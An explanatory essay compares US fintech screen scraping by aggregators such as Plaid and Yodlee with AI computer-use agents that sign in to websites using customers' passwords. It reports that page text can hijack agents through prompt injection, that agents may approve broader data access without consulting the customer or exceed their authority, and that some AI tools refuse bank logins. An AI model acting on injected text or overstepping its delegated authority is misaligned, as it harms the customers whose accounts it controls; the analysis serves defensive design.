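# What fintech screen scraping disputes teach about AI agents that use websites for people

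## How aggregators and AI agents work through a customer's login

In consumer finance, screen scraping means using software to log in to a customer's account with the customer's username and password and copy the data from its pages. Budgeting apps, payment apps and online lenders in the United States relied on it as they grew. Most hired a data aggregator to deal with the banks' websites for them. Aggregators are companies such as Plaid and Yodlee that collect account data from thousands of banks and pass it to apps. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, estimated in *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2023) that 100 million or more people had let an outside company see the data in their accounts, and that such companies made more than 50 billion successful or failed attempts to reach accounts in 2022.

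Computer-use agents are a newer kind of software that can also work through a customer's login. They are AI systems that operate websites through the interface built for people, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. With a customer's password, an agent can log in to a bank, an airline or a power company and carry out a task there. The business then has software logging in as the customer, which banks have dealt with since 1999.

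### A bank link in 2012

In 2012, a customer might have added a checking account to Mint, a popular budgeting app owned by Intuit, the maker of the finance program Quicken. According to Consumerist, Mint had switched from Yodlee's collection system to Intuit's own in late 2010.

The customer picks the bank from a list and types the online-banking username and password into the app. The aggregator stores both on its servers so that it can log in again later. Many bankers thought this was absurd. In The Online Banking Blog's *On-line Aggregators and security* (2009), one banker recalled a 1999 demonstration at VerticalOne, one of the first aggregators, where the presenter explained that customers handed over their passwords and the company scraped their data each night. The banker was sure that nobody would do it, but admitted ten years later that this was wrong.

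A script written for one bank's website logs in overnight. It contains the address of the login page, the names of the fields to fill in, and the route from there to the list of transactions. *Reverse engineering banking apps, an introduction to alternative account access*, by the European aggregator Ibanity, explains two ways to build such a script. It can fetch the page's code and search that text for the figures, or it can control a real browser, filling in boxes and following links.

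Either way, it comes back with material the bank laid out for people to read, which the aggregator has to turn into records. A line on the screen with a date, a grocery store and "41.07" becomes three labeled fields in a database. The CFPB identified this conversion as a source of mistakes, along with any change the bank makes to its pages. By morning the app has the new transactions and can sort them into groceries, rent and so on.

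Aggregators had to repair their scripts whenever a bank redesigned its site. The VirtualBank banker wrote that they often sent this coding work to India, and that fixes arrived almost as fast as the breakages. Bill Harris, who ran the planning app Personal Capital and had spent a decade on Yodlee's board, was also unworried in American Banker's *Why a clear answer to the data-sharing debate remains elusive* (2017): "It's not hard to change a script." That may be true of one script, but Yodlee reported more than 12,500 data sources in its *Form S-1* (2014), the prospectus for its share offering.

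Anyone with the customer's password could do whatever the customer could do on the site, including send money, even though the script was written only to read transactions. The login also looked ordinary to the bank. Infinite Kind, which sells a rival finance program and so had a reason to emphasize this, wrote that services that log in this way "frequently pretend to be a human sitting at a web browser".

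### Imitating the phone app, and the access token

Aggregators can't scrape a bank's website unattended when each login requires more than a password, such as a code from a card reader. Some got around this through the bank's mobile app. Many banks required the card reader only when a customer added a new phone, and afterwards accepted a PIN or fingerprint. The aggregator worked out how the app communicated with the bank's servers and wrote code that enrolled as if it were the customer's new phone. It stored the keys the bank issued during enrollment and could then log in without the customer. Ibanity used such connections until the first half of 2020 for banks that did not yet offer a suitable channel for outside software.

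Plaid did much the same for its first five to seven years, according to Reed McGinley-Stempel, the chief executive of the identity company Stytch, who had worked on Plaid's login and fraud team. He told Asplund, in *Reed McGinley-Stempel, CEO of Stytch, on authentication for AI agents*, that Plaid had no official agreement with many of the banks and disguised its traffic, but that customers had given permission for all of it.

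When the link uses an access token, the customer picks the bank and the app sends the customer to the bank's own website. There the customer logs in, sees who is asking for what, and approves. The bank then issues the aggregator a token, a revocable key that works only for the data or actions the bank attached to it. The aggregator presents the token to the bank's API, an interface built for software, and the bank returns records that are already in labeled fields. Only the bank handles the password. The customer can cancel one app's token on the bank's site without affecting the others. With scraping, a customer who wanted to cut off one app had to change the password, which cut off all of them. The usual protocol for this exchange is OAuth, which is also behind the consent screens that Google shows when another service asks to read a calendar.

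Customers did not always notice whether they were giving their login to their bank or to an aggregator. When Plaid had no API connection to a bank, it typically collected the login on a screen that looked like the bank's page, according to Financial Planning's *Lawsuit against Plaid heightens focus on data privacy issues*.

### One errand by a computer-use agent

Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay this month's electricity bill on the power company's website. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the cycle the agent would follow.

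The developer's program sends the model the instruction and a list of available actions, currently 17, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a point, typing, scrolling, and zooming in on small print. The model has no direct contact with the website. It replies with a request for a screenshot, and the program captures the screen and sends back the image. The model locates the username box in the image and returns a short batch of actions: click at that pixel position, type the username, press Tab, type the password, press Return, and take another screenshot. The program carries these out in order, stops at the first one that fails, and reports back. The next image may show the bill, or it may show an advertisement for paperless billing on top of the bill, in which case the model returns a click on the cross in the corner. This continues until the model replies in plain text that the bill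 is paid and requests no more actions, or until the program reaches the developer's limit on the number of rounds.

The model works without a script written for this power company's website. If the company moves the payment button, the model will look for it in the next screenshot, so most of the maintenance work that occupied aggregators for two decades disappears. But the model can fail in other ways. Anthropic warns that it sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to examine a new screenshot after every step. The model can also send several actions at once, so a single reply can take it all the way through a payment.

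The work is split between machines, which affects who sees what. In Anthropic's setup, the model runs on the company's servers (some other cloud platforms offer it too), while the browser and the program that clicks run in an environment the developer controls. If that environment is a virtual machine in a data center, the power company sees a visit from the data center's network address, and the agent operator, meaning whoever runs the agent and can change or stop it, has the whole session on its own equipment. If the environment is the customer's laptop, the visit comes from the customer's home connection. In both cases, the model receives the screenshots, including any balances and addresses they show. It also receives the password if the developer follows the documentation's suggestion for sites with a login and puts the password in the model's instructions.

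All of the customer's data stays on their own machine only if the AI model runs there too. The Financial Data Exchange (FDX), a North American industry body that writes technical standards for sharing financial data, judged in *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026) that such local models are becoming more viable.

### Who wants what

The customer wants an errand done or their accounts shown on one page, and gives little thought to how it happens. The app's developer wants data from every bank its users might have without negotiating with thousands of banks, and the aggregator sells that access. Plaid now advertises connections to more than 12,000 institutions for more than 9,000 apps and services.

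Aggregators depend on successful account links for revenue. McGinley-Stempel told Asplund that Plaid earned roughly 50 cents to a dollar each time somebody connected an account, and that about 45 percent of users gave up because they had forgotten their bank password. Every extra login step therefore costs an aggregator money, which gives aggregators a financial interest in arguments about security. Aggregators describe themselves as infrastructure, and Yodlee (2026) uses the phrase "neutral pipes". But the CFPB observed that a handful of aggregators profit from the difficulty banks and apps have in connecting directly, and so may not want direct connections to become easier.

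Banks cite safety concerns. They told American Banker that aggregators took more data than they needed and overloaded bank servers at peak times, and that a hacker who broke into an aggregator could steal its customers' credentials. Krebs on Security (2019) also described how thieves could feed stolen logins into apps that aggregators served.

Banks also have commercial reasons, which they mention less. Ryan Caldwell, who ran the aggregator MX, accused them of wanting to hold back interest rates and account numbers because rivals could use these to lure customers away. McKenzie argues in *Open Banking and payments competition* that the whole quarrel is about payments. With an account number, a shop can pull money straight from a customer's bank account over a network that charges 1.85 hundredths of a cent per transaction. On a regulated debit card, the shop pays about 21 cents plus 0.05 percent,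 most of which goes to the customer's bank. McKenzie advises Stripe, which sells the cheaper kind of payment, but the price difference is real. A bank can have both commercial and security motives, and the CFPB thought that many did.

When an AI agent does the task, the agent operator takes the place of the app and the aggregator. FDX's *Agentic AI & Open Finance*, a slide deck from July 2026, separates four layers, each of which can come from a different supplier: the model, the "harness" that runs the loop around it, the tools that fetch data or click, and the product the customer sees. The site operator is any business whose website the software logs in to. McGinley-Stempel reported that large companies badly want to be reachable from AI assistants because they fear competitors who already are, but then hesitate at the last moment because they may be giving away their own customer interface.

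### From 1999 to 2026

The first aggregators appeared around 1999, and in December of that year the North Carolina bank First Union sued the provider of one. It later dropped the suit, and by the fall of 2001, the Kansas City Fed reported, First Union had joined Citigroup, Chase Manhattan and others in offering aggregation under its own brand. The business was still small. About 180,000 people were using VerticalOne's software shortly before the company merged with Yodlee in 2001, according to American Banker's *Aggregation Aggravation*. In 2010 Congress gave consumers a right to their financial data in section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, but left the details to the CFPB. Several large banks temporarily disrupted scraping in late 2015, and soon afterwards Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase began signing agreements for token access. Scraping still accounted for most access in 2021, and for somewhat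 under half by 2023. The final data rule, CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024), did not let banks meet their duty to share data by allowing scraping, and set the first compliance date for April 2026. In June 2025, under a new administration, the bureau announced that it would stop defending the rule in court, and a month later JPMorgan told aggregators that it would charge for access. In February 2026 Yodlee was still writing of "forthcoming" federal rules. FDX, which had set up a task force on AI agents in late 2025, published its brief on them that April, and by July some banks were reporting agents among their website traffic.

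### Where the agent departs from the aggregator

A scraping script does what its author wrote, so an engineer can read it to find out what it will do tomorrow. An AI agent's model chooses each step after seeing the last screen, which is why it can cope with a redesigned page. But anything on the page can also influence its next step, including text that an attacker put there for that purpose, which is called prompt injection. An agent's purpose can also change between visits. A budgeting app always needs transactions, whereas the FDX brief describes an assistant that does budgeting today, mortgage comparison tomorrow and taxes next quarter, each needing different data.

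Aggregators mostly read account data, while AI agents will often act on a customer's behalf. People overstate this difference. In 2001, the Kansas City Fed described a New York company, CashEdge, whose service already let consumers move money between accounts from an aggregation site. An app that reads an account number in order to charge the account also both reads and acts, as McKenzie's payment example shows. Still, acting was the exception, and most North American banks have never built a general way for outside software to make payments or change accounts for a customer. An agent with the customer's password doesn't need one, because it can press the same buttons as the customer.

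The last difference, and probably the most awkward one for banks, is who runs the software. A few aggregators carried most of the traffic, and a bank could telephone them, sue them, or sign a contract with them, although they were not always easy to find. Plaid, for one, spent years hiding its traffic. American Banker quoted Harris saying that Yodlee underwent about 200 security audits a year. By contrast, anyone can assemble a scraping agent at home. The example in the FDX slides combines OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that users instruct over WhatsApp, with a free library for controlling a browser and either an open-source or a commercial model. Many of the major models come with policies meant to inhibit this use, but a customer can pick another model. When a customer assembles the agent, as the April brief points out, there may be no organization to hold accountable if it exceeds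 its authority, because the customer is the only party responsible for it. An assistant that a large company runs on its own servers, however, has an operator as easy to name as Plaid.

### The three roles in the FDX brief

The FDX brief defines an AI agent as an application that can take actions and typically uses a language model to determine its next steps. It sorts agents by their relation to the flow of data, regardless of who runs them.

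In the first role the agent is an API client. For example, a company that categorizes expenses might use token access to a bank to pull transactions every night with a script. If it replaces the script with an agent that decides which accounts and dates to query, the bank still sees the same company using the same credentials.

In the second case, the agent manages consent. A customer connects a budgeting app and tells an assistant to keep the connection going. Over the following years, the assistant completes the consent screen to renew the permission each time it lapses. When the app asks to see investment accounts as well, the assistant may agree without consulting the customer.

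In the third role, the agent logs in with the customer's credentials, which FDX calls an "agentic-era version" of screen scraping. For example, a customer gives an assistant their bank password and asks it to track all their finances. The assistant logs in, navigates the site and reads the transactions off the page, perhaps more often and more widely than any person would. The bank may be unable to tell the assistant's sessions from the customer's.

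FDX does not treat these roles as firm categories, because an agent may switch between them in a single session. In any role, the agent may also go from reading data to moving money, which the brief treats as riskier. The scheme reflects FDX's purpose of promoting token-based APIs, since two of the three roles assume that the site has one. Most websites outside finance do not. McGinley-Stempel told Asplund that, until recently, only a small share of applications had any reason to build a way to delegate access to other software. On most of the web, the agent with the electricity bill can therefore work only by using the customer's password and the site's pages.

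## Choosing how the software signs in

Aggregators usually stored customers' passwords so that their scripts could log in overnight. The builder of an AI agent can do this too, but does not have to. The customer can type the password each time, a password manager can fill it in, the browser can stay logged in, or the agent can use an access token if the site issues one.

Many sites also ask for a one-time code, sent by text message or generated by an app on the customer's phone. With this multi-factor authentication, a thief needs the phone as well as the password. After login, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a small file that the browser sends with every later request. Anyone who copies a valid cookie can usually act as the customer until the session ends.

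| Method | What a thief gets | How to cut off access | One-time codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stores the password | Full use of the account, for every customer in the store, and of other sites where they reused the password | Customer changes the password, which cuts off every other app too | Block overnight logins unless someone finds a way around them |
| Customer types it each time | Nothing from a store, though malware or a fake page can catch the typing | Log out | Customer enters them |
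| Password manager fills it | Nothing from the agent operator; a great deal from the manager, if the thief gets in | Refuse the next request or disconnect the manager | Manager fills codes it generates itself; customer handles texted ones |
| Browser stays logged in | Use of the account until the session ends, without password or code | Log out, or end the session from the site's settings | Customer answers at login, and perhaps again before a payment |
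| Access token | Only the data or actions attached to the token | Customer or site cancels that one token | Customer answers on the site's own page when approving |

A bank can protect a password better than an aggregator can. The bank only checks passwords, so it can keep a scrambled version that nobody can turn back into the original. The aggregator has to enter the original on the bank's page. Don Cardinal, then the managing director of FDX, told the security journalist Brian Krebs that aggregators stored logins in encrypted form (KrebsOnSecurity, 2019), but their servers still needed the decryption key every time a script ran.

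Asking the customer to type the password is enough for jobs that happen once. Lenders in Australia, for example, often collect an applicant's bank transactions only once, according to the Australian Treasury's *Screen scraping* (2023), a discussion paper on whether to regulate the practice. Asking the customer doesn't work for a budgeting app that updates at night, and it works for an AI agent only if the customer is present when the login page appears. The program that runs the agent should stop taking screenshots while the customer types.

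When an agent uses a customer's logged-in session, the risk of theft depends a lot on where the browser runs. If it runs on the customer's laptop, a thief has to break into laptops one at a time, whereas one break-in at the agent operator's data center could expose thousands of live sessions. Banks usually end idle sessions within minutes, which limits the damage, but a shop or an email provider may leave a customer logged in for weeks.

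### Getting past the one-time code

The Australian Treasury noted that one-time codes can interrupt scraping. Besides imitating the bank's phone app, aggregators could pass the bank's request for a code on to the customer, which lost them some customers, or persuade the bank to stop asking. Brian Costello, a Yodlee vice president, told KrebsOnSecurity that because banks knew the company, "we've set up turning off MFA with many of them". Instead of requiring a code, many of these banks checked that the login came from Yodlee's network addresses or software.

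Akoya, which sells banks the token connections that compete with scraping, pointed out in *Your customers' AI agents are coming* (2026) that an AI agent with access to the customer's email or texts may be able to read the sign-in code itself, without the bank's cooperation. The customer's phone then no longer protects the account from anyone who takes over the agent. A password manager that stores both the password and the secret used to calculate an app's codes has a milder form of this weakness, because one break-in exposes both.

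Passkeys are harder to work around. A passkey is a cryptographic key that stays with the customer's device or password manager and answers a challenge from the genuine site, so there is nothing to type or copy from a screen. Stored passwords will become less useful as more sites adopt passkeys.

### How thieves used aggregators

The best-documented harm from aggregators begins with credential stuffing, in which thieves take usernames and passwords stolen from one site and try them in bulk on others, hoping that people have reused them. KrebsOnSecurity reported in August 2019 that thieves then entered the working logins into budgeting apps that relied on aggregators, without having to break into the aggregators themselves. If the bank had waived the one-time code for the aggregator, the thief could see the balance and recent transactions with only a password. Alex Holden, whose firm Hold Security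 monitors criminal forums, said that thieves sold this information cheaply to others who specialized in emptying accounts.

Those buyers could use the details to make a phishing message more convincing, or bribe a phone-shop employee to move the victim's number to a phone the buyers controlled. They could also take money with read-only access. To link a bank account, some payment services deposit a few cents in it and ask the customer to report the exact amounts. A thief who could read the victim's transactions could report those amounts and link the victim's bank account to a payment account the thief controlled.

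Two months later, a security chief at a US credit union told Krebs on Security that thieves had broken into several dozen customer accounts in a week. The logins appeared automated, reaching another account every five to ten minutes for several 12-hour stretches. At that pace, three stretches would produce more than 200 accounts, so one of the figures is probably inexact. The aggregator often did not pass on the credit union's request for a code. NCR, whose online banking platform served hundreds of institutions, temporarily blocked Mint and QuickBooks, both owned by Intuit. The security chief suspected a breach at one of them, but Intuit found no sign of one. NCR said it had been investigating a report about a single user. Krebs thought the victims had clearly reused passwords.

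US authorities reported something similar. In September 2019, the director of FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that tracks financial crime, said that criminals in some cases "appear to be using" aggregators to take over accounts and send fraudulent wires, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN's Blanco Warns on Account Takeover Risk from Fintech Aggregators* (2019). The FBI's industry notice *Cyber Actors Conduct Credential Stuffing Attacks Against US Financial Sector* (2020) describes a case in which unidentified criminals used aggregation software to link accounts they controlled to customers' accounts at the same mid-sized institution. Between January and August 2020, they took more than $3.5 million through checks and bank transfers. The institution had also reported a "constant barrage" of login attempts, but the FBI could not say whether the same people were responsible for both.

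The notice also reported nearly 50,000 accounts compromised since 2017 and found that up to 75 percent of credential stuffing attacks on the financial industry in mid-2019 targeted APIs. Neither figure should be attributed to aggregators. The first covers credential stuffing against banks, insurers and investment firms generally, and the second covers APIs of all kinds, including those behind banks' own phone apps. The FBI had noticed that APIs were less likely to require a one-time code, and its recommendations included requiring one when an aggregator first gains access to an account.

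In these cases, people who had never used an aggregator could lose money because their bank had relaxed its checks for logins that came through services like Mint. Likewise, if a site skips the one-time code for logins from a well-known AI agent operator, thieves will open accounts with that operator and type in stolen passwords.

### The breach that has not come to light

Critics most feared a break-in at an aggregator. In 2017 American Banker also raised the risk that a dishonest employee would misuse customers' banking passwords, or that a fraudster would pose as an aggregator to collect them. Bill Harris of Personal Capital replied that no aggregator had publicly announced a data breach, whereas several banks had. In 2023 the Australian Treasury still knew of no reported large-scale breach at a scraping provider, though it expected serious consequences for consumers if one lost their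 passwords.

Losses traced to particular aggregators are rare too. A senior official at ASIC, the Australian financial regulator, told a parliamentary inquiry in early 2020 that there was "no evidence of which we're aware of any consumer loss from screen scraping", as iTnews' *CBA reveals screen scrapers double its customer fraud propensity* reported. That September, the inquiry's committee cited ASIC's position and declined to recommend a ban, according to Raiz Invest's *Parliamentary inquiry rejects calls to ban screen-scraping* (2020). Raiz uses scraping in its own investment app and welcomed the result. The clearest US case is the $3.5 million one, in which the thieves themselves used the aggregation software.

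This record is decent evidence that thieves have not stolen and used millions of bank passwords from a large aggregator. If they had, fraud would have been concentrated among that aggregator's customers, and banks had the data to notice this and a strong reason to publicize it.

It is much weaker evidence about small leaks. A stolen password looks the same to a bank whether it came from an aggregator, a hacked online shop or a fake login page. When the credit union's accounts were robbed, the people closest to the case disagreed about where the passwords had come from. A dishonest employee who copied a hundred passwords would probably leave no public trace, and a customer who got the money back would have little reason to investigate.

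A clean record also does not mean that the yearly risk is tiny. Suppose five large aggregators each operated for 20 years without a mass theft, for a total of 100 company-years. If each company had a 3 percent chance of a theft per year, a record that clean would still occur about one time in 20, even though the five companies together would average one theft roughly every seven years.

Regulators have examined at least one aggregator. Yodlee states on its *Security Office* page that US banking agencies examine it under the Bank Service Company Act, which covers companies that provide services to banks. The resulting report, which a bank can get from its regulator, is a better source on Yodlee's security than news coverage. In a letter to those agencies, Yodlee (2021) described the scope more narrowly, as its relationships with large financial institutions, so it is unclear how far the examinations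 covered its work for independent apps. Members of the public cannot read the results.

Under the CFPB's 2024 data rule, a company that stored customers' logins could be "needlessly exposing consumers to harm" and so breaking the law on unfair practices, even without a breach, according to American Banker's *What the CFPB's open banking rule will do to data privacy, security*. The bureau allowed exceptions, for example when the customer's bank had less than $850 million in assets and so did not have to build an interface for outside software.

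### Do customers of aggregators expose their passwords less often?

Harris also argued that scraping made customers safer. People who used Mint or Personal Capital logged in to their banks less often, so malware and fake pages had fewer chances to capture their passwords. A thief who stole the login to the budgeting app could see the data but not take any money.

The first half of this is plausible. Someone who checks accounts at four banks every week types a bank password 208 times a year. With an aggregator, they type each password once, and again whenever a link breaks. But the aggregator then holds copies that thieves can attack at any time, so the customer has traded many small risks for one shared with everyone else whose passwords the aggregator stores. Harris gave no figures to show which was larger.

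Harris used the same argument against tokens. Banks chose when a token expired, anywhere from a day to a year after issue, and the customer then had to type the bank password again. A customer with four banks would log in four times a year with one-year tokens, the same as with scraping at its best, and 1,460 times with one-day tokens. His objection is therefore sound for short-lived tokens but weak against tokens in general. Harris also worried that pop-up login windows train people to fall for fake ones. That was reasonable, but an app that collects bank passwords on its own screen teaches a worse habit, which is giving the password to someone other than the bank.

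The second half of the argument looks weaker now, because the small-deposit trick that Krebs described two years later lets a thief who can only view an account take money from it.

Bank figures link aggregators to fraud but don't establish that aggregators cause it. Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the parliamentary inquiry in 2020 that customers with logins through an identifiable aggregator were at least twice as likely to suffer fraud, a statistically significant difference. iTnews noted that the bank did not claim to know the cause. People who hand over their passwords may be careless in other ways. Thieves who test stolen passwords through aggregators could also produce this pattern, because the data would count their victims as aggregator users.

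JPMorgan's later numbers raise the same problem. A 2025 memo found that transfers involving aggregators were 69 percent more likely to lead to fraud claims, and attributed $50 million of losses that year to them, according to FinTech Weekly's *JPMorgan to Charge Fintech Aggregators for Data Access*. JPMorgan was then preparing to charge aggregators for access. The memo covered traffic through the bank's API, so even if its figures are right, they are not evidence about stored passwords. They suggest that a dedicated channel does not eliminate fraud. A thief who can log in as the customer can also approve a token as the customer, although Cardinal's point was that the approval happens on the bank's own page, where the bank's fraud checks fully apply.

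For AI agents, the reply works only with some login methods. An agent that receives the password in its instructions gets a new copy with every task, and any log of those instructions stores one too. If a password manager fills in the login instead, the customer types nothing and the password is less exposed.

### One million passwords and one million tokens

Suppose thieves copy one million bank passwords from one aggregator and one million tokens from another. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

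Suppose a fifth of the password customers have banks that don't ask for a code when someone logs in from a new device. The thieves can immediately open those 200,000 accounts and send payments from them. They still need the code for the other 800,000, and if they get it by trickery or hijacking in one case out of a thousand, that adds 800 accounts. They can also try the passwords on other sites. Nearly 60 percent of people in a 2020 survey cited by the FBI admitted reusing at least one password, so it is reasonable to assume that 300,000 of the stolen passwords also open an email or shopping account.

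The aggregator can only warn the customers and their banks, and somebody then has to change each password. If half the customers are protected after a week, 100,000 of the accounts that had no code are still exposed.

The tokens let the thieves read balances and transactions, but not pay anyone. Reading 50 accounts a second, they would need about five and a half hours to copy all million. They would have the records of 180,000 people if the aggregator noticed within an hour, and everybody's if it took a day. The banks can then cancel all the tokens without waiting for customers to act, although the customers have to link their accounts again. A bank can also require the aggregator's own secret key with every token, which makes the stolen tokens useless unless the thieves took that key as well.

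So tokens do not necessarily protect customers' privacy. Akoya also notes that canceling access does nothing about data that has already left the bank. Tokens do change how much money is at risk and how long it takes to stop the damage, but even that depends on what the bank attaches to them. If a token also returns account numbers, thieves could use the small-deposit trick for as long as the token works.

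An AI agent that pays bills needs a token that can make payments, which brings the risk of a stolen token closer to that of a stolen password. A token that can pay only the power company, up to $300 a month, is almost useless to a thief. One that can pay anyone any amount is nearly as dangerous as the password, though the bank can still cancel it in one step.

A token is therefore the best choice for an agent wherever a site issues one. By April 2026 most financial data connections in North America used token-based APIs, according to FDX. On sites that don't issue tokens, it is better for the customer or a password manager to fill in the login. Storing the password makes sense only for work that has to run unattended on a site with no other way to sign in, and even then the operator should not hold the means of generating the sign-in code.

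### What agent products do now

Customers using a browser agent used to have to either give it their password or take control and type it themselves at the login page. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* describes a third option, which Anthropic and the password manager 1Password introduced in 2026.

When Anthropic's Claude reaches a login page, it requests the login from 1Password, which shows the customer which saved login Claude has requested. The customer can refuse, or approve that login or another one with a fingerprint or similar check. Claude then stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the username, the password and the one-time code, if the customer has set up 1Password to generate it. 1Password checks that the page hasn't exposed any of these, and clears the boxes if the login fails. Anthropic's *Get started with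 1Password for Claude* states that the password and code never reach the model or Anthropic's systems, and that approval lasts for one task.

The method can warn customers when an agent lands on a fake bank page, an advantage its makers don't emphasize. 1Password suggests a saved login only when the web address matches the one on file, according to its help page. No suggestion appears on a fake page, though the customer can override this warning by searching for the login by hand.

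It is also limited. The beta ran only on Macs and for paying Claude customers, did not support passkeys, and could have trouble with sites that let people sign in through Google. More importantly, it protects the password but not the account. Once Claude is logged in, it can press any button the customer could, and text on a page might still hijack it through prompt injection. The approval expires with the task, but the website's own rules determine how long the session lasts, so the browser may remain logged in until someone logs out.

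Browserbase, which rents out cloud browsers for agents, offers a similar arrangement with 1Password. Its page *Secure credentials for AI agents* promises approval prompts on the customer's phone or computer, a record of each use, and no passwords in its logs. This addresses the risk of storing passwords, but the logged-in browsers still run on a company's servers, and anyone who broke into those servers could use the sessions while they lasted.

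Robinhood, the stock-trading app, restricts what an agent can reach. Its accounts for agents hold money separately and have spending limits and a switch that shuts the agent off, though the customer carries the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. For customers who will share a login regardless of advice, the most useful idea is probably to share one for an account with little money in it.

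Some popular AI tools refuse when a customer asks them to log in to a bank and fetch transactions, according to a July 2026 webinar recap by FDX (2026). FDX did not name the tools, and it promotes the API route that these refusals favor. It also said that open-source tools could still log in and fetch the data, and that banks reported this traffic rising and found it harder to detect than scraping from big data centers.

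Customers still ask software to sign in for them. In October, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, listed Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks rushing to contain the risks from unvetted agents in customers' accounts. Mills told CBS News that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, 2026).

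The refusals have some value because they keep bank passwords out of some large companies' systems, but they also push determined customers toward agents they assemble themselves. A customer who sends a bank password to such an agent over WhatsApp leaves a copy in the chat history, another on the computer where the agent runs, and possibly a third with the company that supplies the model. This arrangement avoids creating a store of a million passwords for a thief to steal, but nobody runs 200 security audits a year on it.

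## Getting informed consent and limiting the use of data

A customer who types a bank password into an app may not know which company receives it, how much data that company will copy, or for how long. Fintech apps usually covered these points in a privacy policy that customers accepted by pressing "Continue". Surveys and lawsuits since 2018 give a fair idea of how much customers understood and what aggregators changed when forced to.

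### What app users knew

Most of the survey evidence comes from The Clearing House, which runs US payment networks and was owned by 24 financial institutions in 2019. It was campaigning for banks to replace shared passwords with token connections, so worrying results helped its case.

In 2018, The Clearing House surveyed 1,500 consumers who used fintech apps. Nearly a quarter said they would not use an app that stored their bank login, although many apps did so (*As Fintech Apps Become More Popular, Consumer Privacy Concerns Persist, Survey Finds*, 2018). When it surveyed 1,999 app users online a year later, 80 percent were "not fully aware" that apps or other companies might store their bank username and password (*New Research Reveals Most Consumers Unaware of Financial Data Collection Practices*, 2019).

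The Clearing House's *2021 Consumer Survey* (2021) reported the best-known figure, that 73 percent of 2,013 app users did not know that fintech apps had access to their bank username and password. Akoya, which has the same commercial interest in tokens, repeated the figure in August 2026 and predicted that AI agents would make the gap in understanding much worse.

The 73 percent comes from a chart of nine kinds of information, including the customer's email address, home address and date of birth. For each of the nine, at least 58 percent of respondents said they did not know that apps had it. People generally know that they gave an app their email address at signup, so many respondents probably misunderstood the question or answered it carelessly. Some who said that the app did not have their password were right. If their bank used tokens, they had typed the password only on the bank's own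 site. If they used the payment app Venmo, Plaid received the password and Venmo did not.

A second figure, 78 percent, has been described in stronger terms than the survey supports. Only 22 percent of respondents were "extremely aware" that apps regularly access customers' data even after customers close or delete the app. The Clearing House called the other 78 percent "largely unaware" in its press release, *New Research Reveals Consumers Remain Uninformed of Fintech App Data Collection Practices* (2021), and wrote in the full report that they "didn't know". Akoya later wrote that they had "no idea". But the 78 percent would include anyone who was fairly aware.

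Many respondents misunderstood how long apps could access their data. Twenty-three percent knew that access lasted until they withdrew consent or changed their bank login, another 21 percent thought it never ended, and 37 percent thought it ended when they closed or deleted the app. On average, 77 percent had not read all the terms of the apps they used.

After the questionnaire explained these practices, the share of respondents who felt confident about their data privacy fell from 73 to 50 percent. But only 40 percent said they were less likely to keep using the apps, down 13 points from 2019.

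### The class action against Plaid

Between May and July 2020, consumers filed five lawsuits against Plaid, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California merged them into one. The court's *Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2021) summarizes their allegations. They alleged that people setting up Venmo picked their bank from a list and then saw a Plaid login screen with that bank's logo and colors. Venmo seemed to have sent them to the bank, but their username and password went to Plaid.

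In early 2020, the largest text on the screen before it read "Venmo uses Plaid to link your bank." Smaller text said that the customer's credentials would "never be made accessible to Venmo", but not that Plaid would keep them. The smallest text, above a large Continue button, stated that by continuing, customers agreed to Plaid's privacy policy. According to the plaintiffs, nothing marked this as a link or explained what Plaid was.

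Venmo needed to confirm that the customer owned the account, but the plaintiffs alleged that Plaid took everything it could reach, including an average of 3,700 transactions per person and details of children's accounts that appeared under a parent's login. They also alleged that Plaid sold the data. Banking Dive (2020) reported that Plaid rejected a similar accusation from TD Bank in October 2020, telling American Banker that it was known for "never selling or renting consumers' personal information".

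In April 2021 the judge dismissed four statutory claims and let others continue, including invasion of privacy and breach of California's anti-phishing law. Two months later, before any court had decided who was right, the parties agreed to settle for $58 million. About 98 million people were eligible, which works out to 59 cents each, but only some 1.26 million filed claims, so the lawyers expected to pay about $31.50 per claim. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022), the judge observed that no class member had lost money out of pocket through the alleged conduct.

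Plaid also had to change its product. The court set out the terms in its *Order on Motion for Preliminary Approval of a Class Action Settlement* (2021):

- The consent screen must name Plaid, explain that Plaid links the accounts, and require the customer to agree to its privacy policy by a clear action.
- The screen for the username and password must state that the customer is providing them to Plaid, and its background must not use the bank's color scheme.
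- Plaid may store only the kinds of data that the customer's app requested or that Plaid needs to offer its services, unless the customer expressly agrees to more.
- Plaid must delete transaction records of people whose apps never asked for transactions, and the data of customers whose stored logins it knows no longer work.

The exception for data that Plaid needs "to offer its services" is broad, and Plaid initially decides what it covers. Each commitment also lasted only three years, and the settlement took effect on August 25, 2022, according to Top Class Actions' *Plaid Data Privacy $58M Class Action Settlement*. Plaid had up to 180 days to make the changes, so the last commitment expired by February 2026. Plaid may well have kept these practices, but the settlement no longer requires it to.

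### The banks' suits over the same screens

TD Bank sued Plaid in October 2020 for trademark infringement and false advertising. It accused Plaid of copying its logo and green color scheme to "dupe" customers into thinking they were logging in to the bank. Plaid replied that the design helped people choose the right account. TD moved to dismiss the case in April 2021 after a settlement and did not disclose the terms. Barclays brought a similar suit, which also ended in a settlement, according to FX News Group's *Court dismisses Barclays trademark infringement case against Plaid*.

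PNC sued Plaid in December 2020, and the case came within weeks of a trial. In August 2024 the judge ruled that a jury would have to decide all the claims (Tushnet, 2024, *Plaid must face jury on PNC's TM/advertising claims*). The judge cited evidence that Plaid's chief executive had told employees not to email the banks when Plaid added more than 6,000 bank logos to its screens. But PNC had seen demonstrations of the screens and had worked with Plaid for much of the four years before it objected. PNC also part-owned Plaid's competitor Akoya, so the judge thought a jury could conclude that PNC was suing mainly to weaken Plaid.

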